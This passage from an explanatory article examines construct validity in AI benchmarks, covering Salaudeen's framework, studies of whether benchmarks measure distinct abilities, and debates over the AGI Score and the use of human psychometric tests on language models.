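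A mismatch between the network and the scores would be hard to interpret. If a model did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, for example, the tests might be poor or the theory might not fit AI. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing.

### Three other views of validity

The psychologist Samuel Messick treated every form of validity as part of construct validity, because any use of a score depends on what the score means, and evidence about content, prediction and consequences all bears on that meaning. Salaudeen and colleagues side with Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that this view hides important differences between uses. If Olympiad scores reliably predict linear algebra scores, people can use them to make that prediction while theorists still disagree about what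 the Olympiad scores measure.

Salaudeen's own research gives a reason to take Messick's side seriously, though. Shortcuts such as the portable X-ray machine also predict well until conditions change, so knowing why a score predicts something helps people judge when it will stop.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the test itself. As Freiesleben explains their 2004 account, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores, as temperature changes a thermometer's reading. Validity is then a factual question that doesn't depend on what anyone claims. Borsboom therefore finds correlations insufficient, since two tests can agree for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

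For AI, this view would require evidence that something inside a model corresponds to reasoning. Freiesleben replies that research on models' internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrower things, such as how a model does addition. Salaudeen's team follows Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The team thinks its framework works whether constructs are real properties of AI systems or just useful terms. This position may be enough for practical decisions, but it doesn't resolve Borsboom's worry about tests that agree for the wrong reason.

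Salaudeen and Hanna Wallach's group disagree mostly about where to start. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument used to measure it and the resulting measurements. They argue that AI researchers tend to skip the definition. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of asking crowdworkers to label outputs as stereotyping without first defining the concept. If two such studies get different results, it is hard to tell whether one measured stereotyping badly or the two used different meanings of the term.

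Salaudeen's team agrees that definitions are needed but also lets people start from an existing score and ask what claims it supports. This helps a buyer or regulator who cannot redesign the test, but working backwards may produce only claims too narrow to answer the buyer's question. Angelina Wang worked on both papers, so the two groups are not really opposed.

### Advice to policymakers

The main recommendation in the Stanford brief is that developers who want to deploy AI in critical areas such as healthcare should first have to state which capability claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for them. Salaudeen and colleagues also urge US policymakers to include validity in requirements for testing before deployment.

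Developers know the most about their own tests, but they have an interest in reading the results favourably. The paper partly addresses this by calling for joint reviews that include outside auditors. It also calls for stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. A claim that a system can reason well enough for medical triage would need independent replication, while a claim that it can reason well enough for a puzzle game could be accepted on much less evidence.

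Salaudeen and colleagues take an example from existing law, Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which they read as naming benchmarks among the indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk. A high-risk classification brings significantly more obligations for the developer. If the benchmarks don't capture the risk, regulators could be falsely reassured about a dangerous model or, as the brief adds, needlessly restrict a safe one. Regulators also have to choose a threshold, and the paper notes that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the context.

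### Are the ratings more than opinion?

Salaudeen's team rates each form of validity for each GPQA claim as reasonable, in need of caution or insufficient, and calls these ratings subjective. "Reasonable" means that the obvious risks have been addressed, but experts may disagree about which risks are obvious. Deciding which form of validity is at issue can also require judgement. The paper's definitions use the step from Olympiad problems to textbook linear algebra as an example of external validity, but the paper later describes the same step as a case where criterion validity matters most.

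The team describes the framework as a theoretical foundation for empirical work. A direct test would have independent raters judge the same claims, then check whether the claims they rated highly turned out to be right more often. Two papers from 2026 take a more limited approach and measure some of the things raters would otherwise have to guess.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models similarly (convergent evidence), and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less (discriminant evidence). They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four with formatting problems, and analysed the remaining 48.

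Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. The researchers also measured how much AUROC improved when they predicted a model's individual answers on two benchmarks by assuming two separate abilities instead of one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from assuming two abilities |
|---|---|
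| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. The large gain for that pair shows that the method can separate concepts when they differ, but it did not separate reasoning from knowledge.

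Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, had an average correlation with reasoning scores that was 0.15 higher than with other bias scores. One BBQ question describes Maria and John going to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. In a joint analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

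These results make it harder to claim that a high score on a reasoning benchmark shows reasoning rather than knowledge. But Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many tests. Distinct abilities also correlate in people. Without a nomological network specifying how strongly reasoning and knowledge should correlate in AI, the finding could mean that the benchmarks are poor or that the two abilities improve together. The study is also not fully independent of the framework, because Wang and Koyejo worked on both.

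Analysing individual answers requires data that evaluators rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each question, each model's response and the testing conditions. The researchers also built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

One of their examples is a bAbI task meant to test basic deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped questions by which models got them right, questions with the same correct answer largely fell into the same group. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name, which can't be seen from overall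 accuracy alone.

The same paper supplies some of the evidence that was missing for GPQA. GPQA scores tracked results on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, more closely for questions that need multi-step quantitative work than for questions that mostly need recall. This suggests that GPQA measures more than memorised facts, although skill at calculation could produce the same pattern. The researchers call the finding descriptive. GPT-5 drafted the question-type labels, and people then revised them.

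Published questions and answers may end up in training data, which would make later scores meaningless. The researchers reply that evaluators could delay publication or give access only to verified users, and that open records would help outsiders detect contamination. Artificial Analysis has instead given more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming. This protects the scores, but outsiders cannot check what the scores measure without seeing the questions.

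## Can human intelligence tests define and measure AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks, but people disagree about how to tell when it has arrived. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed an answer that uses tests designed for people. Salaudeen is the twentieth of the paper's 33 authors, so we can't assume that any particular argument in it is Salaudeen's. Salaudeen also co-authored *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (Sühr and colleagues, 2025), which was published three months earlier.

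### The ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a "well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. The theory rests on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, co-authored the paper.

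The AGI Score covers ten abilities adapted from CHC theory, each worth 10 percentage points, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
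| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
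| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond "L" as soon as an arrow points left | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's score is the sum of smaller scores. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning consist of 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for understanding other people's beliefs, 1 out of 1 for planning and 0 out of 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning.

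For the AGI Score, the paper describes tasks and sets some pass marks, but it doesn't supply a dataset to download and run. People grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and the authors accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the pattern puzzles found in many IQ tests. A system gets half marks if it beats the average person and full marks if it reaches the 90th percentile. To test memory storage, a grader might show the system a story, wait until it has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask about the plot in a new session with search tools switched off.

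Many of the pass marks are all or nothing, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that an ability is absent. For example, GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. To earn them, a system must invent answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A system that invented answers to 6% would also get zero.

### Workarounds and limitations

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that can't store new memories can reread an entire codebase or conversation each time, using its working memory instead. They object that this takes a lot of computation and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A model that recalls facts unreliably can likewise look them up with a search tool, but that doesn't give it a lasting memory of its own experiences.

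The paper also acknowledges that its examples are in English and reflect one culture, that its knowledge tests cover only selected subjects, and that it leaves out physical skills. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than a college degree, so "well-educated adult" is a somewhat misleading label. Full marks require, among other things, multivariate calculus and a top-decile result on Raven's matrices. The paper gives human baselines for individual tests but no AGI Score for any person.

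In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now historical, so they can't show whether that forecast was right. Later progress in mathematics can't either, because GPT-5 already had full marks there. Checking the forecast properly would require grading newer models on the whole list, especially on memory. The forecast was cautious, though, because a system that fails a single component falls short of 100%.

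### Do the ten abilities add up?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weight to prioritise breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that equal weighting treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system earns 9 points across two abilities whether it scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage, or 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds thinks these failures aren't equivalent, because a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence.

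Modest changes to the weights don't change GPT-5's total much. Counting memory storage twice gives 52%, and dropping speed gives 60%. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory into one ability gives 61%, which shows that "equal" weights depend on how finely one divides the mind into abilities.

Changing the method of adding up makes a much bigger difference. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths compensate for severe weaknesses. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages, controlled by a number $p$:

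$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\max(s_i,\varepsilon)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the available points that a system earns for ability $i$. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at $p=0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root). The constant $\varepsilon$, set at one millionth, replaces any score of zero, because the formula breaks down at zero when $p$ is negative. The final measure is the average over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1:

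$$\text{AGI}_{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\text{AGI}_p\,dp$$

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p=1$) | 27% | 58% |
| $p=0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p=0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the total above. The 24% comes mostly from one ability. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would go up by only 3 points, but the same formula would give about 55% instead of 24%. The result also depends on the arbitrary constant. Replacing zeros with 1% instead of one millionth raises GPT-5 from 24% to about 36%, although nothing about the model has changed. (These recalculations put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which reproduces the published figures. The paper describes a scale from 0 to 100.)

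Fourati supports the lower number by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak evidence, since there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match.

The objection about compensation also applies only to partial scores. A system with no memory storage can score at most 90%, so it can't qualify as AGI under the original definition, however good it is at everything else. But the ordinary average can make such a system look nearly finished. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point themselves, using the example of a system that scores 90% but has a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

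Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, focuses more on the choices built into a definition and who gets to make them. "Better than the average human" does not specify which humans, tasks or conditions. The paper takes the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checks it against several kinds of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under the psychometric definition. Someone could therefore borrow the phrase "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks's team without accepting the demanding list of tests behind it. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says independent raters still need to try the method.

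### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues object to a more basic step, from a score on a human test to a conclusion about a human-like trait. Their argument, which became a position paper at the 2026 ICML conference, goes roughly as follows:

1. A human test is a measuring instrument. It relies on a model of how a trait affects people's answers, with numbers estimated from a particular human population.
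2. In a new population, the test measures the same trait only if that model still holds. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance, and it needs to be checked with data.
3. There is little such evidence for language models, and the checks on personality tests have gone badly.
4. Agreement between benchmarks can't fill the gap. Models may do well on many tests simply because they are large and had a lot of training data, which might not be the same as being intelligent.
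5. Researchers should therefore stop reading these scores as measurements of human traits and develop tests for traits that matter in AI.

Their worked example is a personality question that asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The question is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait (the strength of the link between trait and answer) was 0.60. The square of the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains:

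$$0.60^2 = 0.36 \qquad 0.25^2 \approx 0.06$$

GPT-4 took the whole questionnaire 100 times. Open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers but only 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

This shows why one can't assume measurement invariance, but the study is very different from the AGI Score. Sühr and colleagues treated repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population, a choice they admit is disputed. They also had to exclude 18 questions because GPT-4 always gave the same answer to them. And questions about one's own personality don't have right answers, as maths problems do.

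The bar exam is a more relevant case. GPT-4 passed it, and Sühr and colleagues warn that results like this encourage misplaced trust. A US judge has since sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented. A human lawyer who knows enough to pass the exam is unlikely to make up cases by accident, but we can't infer the same about a language model that passes. The first two premises are therefore hard to dispute, and they put the burden of proof on whoever uses the test. They don't show that every human test fails for AI, so the call to "stop" goes further than the evidence supports.

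In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet pointed out that developers can study the tasks in a human intelligence test and build the solutions into a program. He wanted tests of general ability to measure the learning of new skills rather than stored knowledge. By that standard the AGI Score is generous, since GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where a model can draw on vast training data. Others question the human standard altogether. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in *Science* which argues that the old focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI.

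### Can both papers be right?

An appendix to the paper by Sühr and colleagues offers a way to reconcile it with the AGI Score. It distinguishes two ways in which test results $x_i$ or $y_i$ can relate to an abstract property:

$$\text{reflective:}\quad x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\xi + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad \text{formative:}\quad \eta = \tau + \sum_i \gamma_i y_i + \delta$$

In a reflective model, the property $\xi$ causes the results. For example, people with better working memory do better on several memory tests, and the loading $\lambda_i$ gives the strength of the effect on each test. In a formative model, the results define the property $\eta$, with weights $\gamma_i$. A decathlon total is formative because the organisers decided which events count, so nobody has to show that one underlying trait causes good results in both the javelin and the 1,500 metres.

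If the AGI Score works like a decathlon, the two papers are compatible. The ten abilities are the events, and 100% is the standard a system must reach to count as human-level. CHC theory is then a source of ideas about what to include, and AI abilities don't need to be organised like human ones.

In *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, a 2026 lecture, Salaudeen draws a related distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic constructs. Researchers discover intrinsic constructs by finding behaviours that rise and fall together and naming the group. For extrinsic constructs, people start with behaviours they want, then group and name them. Salaudeen gives safety and fairness as examples of extrinsic constructs, and a human-level standard would fit there too. But Salaudeen lists intelligence and reasoning as intrinsic, so a list of tasks chosen in advance would not be enough to establish either. The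 lecture slides cite the paper by Sühr and colleagues but don't mention "A Definition of AGI", so this reconciliation is an inference and not Salaudeen's own explanation.

The reconciliation also works only for part of "A Definition of AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues want to find out whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and treat workarounds as hiding a real deficit. These claims about how an artificial mind is organised need the kind of evidence that Sühr and colleagues ask for. In their May 2025 validity framework, Salaudeen and colleagues had similarly warned that a map of human intelligence, which they used as an illustration, might not carry over to AGI.

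Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point. They say they weight all ten abilities equally because fluid reasoning, which strongly predicts people's performance on other cognitive tests, may not do so in AI. But the ten categories themselves come from correlations between people's test results. If those correlations don't hold in AI, the categories may not apply to it.

Salaudeen's AI Construct Lexis, listed in the lecture as in preparation, would start from AI systems instead. He asks which intrinsic constructs are stable in AI, whether some types of system need different tests for the same construct, and what counts as a sample or a population of AI systems. The last question is a practical problem for anyone who wants to repeat factor analysis on models. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many were variants of a few originals.

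### How valid is the AGI Score?

The forms of validity in Salaudeen's framework can also be applied directly to the AGI Score. The assessment below is independent of Salaudeen and the critics above. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) repeats the old lesson from psychometrics that a sound theory doesn't automatically produce a working test, and that lesson applies here.

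**Content validity** is the strongest of the four. The list covers text, images and sound, and it includes memory across sessions, which a one-off exam can't test. But some of the weights are odd. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while speed as a whole is worth 10. The weights matter little for a system that scores 100%, but they affect every comparison between lower scores.

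**Structural validity** is largely untested. Establishing it would require evidence that AI systems' results fall into something like these ten groups, and two models are far too few to show that. Desai and colleagues' study of 48 benchmarks gives some reason for doubt, since it couldn't clearly separate reasoning from knowledge. Sühr and colleagues describe how psychologists spent decades gathering evidence that working memory and short-term memory are separate in people, but "A Definition of AGI" treats them as the same thing.

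Testing **convergent validity** requires giving many models other measures of the same abilities. GPT-5 got 70% of the points for on-the-spot reasoning but at most about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. The two measures could still agree, since ARC-AGI-2 may just be harder, but confirming this would require checking whether they rank a larger set of models in the same order. Several graders should also score the same model independently. If their totals differed by 10 points, a 5-point gap between two systems would mean little.

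**Discriminant validity** is weak, because one missing ability can lower several scores. GPT-4 got zero for both visual and auditory processing. It also lost 8 of the 10 points for working memory on tasks that involve images or sounds, so 28 of its 73 missing points are on tasks that a system without sight or hearing would struggle even to attempt. A model may also pass a test without using the ability it is meant to measure. Salaudeen's lecture mentions a test that asks how many legs the animals in a picture have, which seems to require visual reasoning, but a model may rely on what it already knows about animals. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another and that many tasks test them in combination.

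The ten separate scores are therefore more useful than the total. They support fairly specific claims, such as that GPT-5 couldn't remember a story from an earlier session under the test's rules. The total doesn't justify saying that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, because nothing shows that the remaining points are as easy to gain as the ones it already had.
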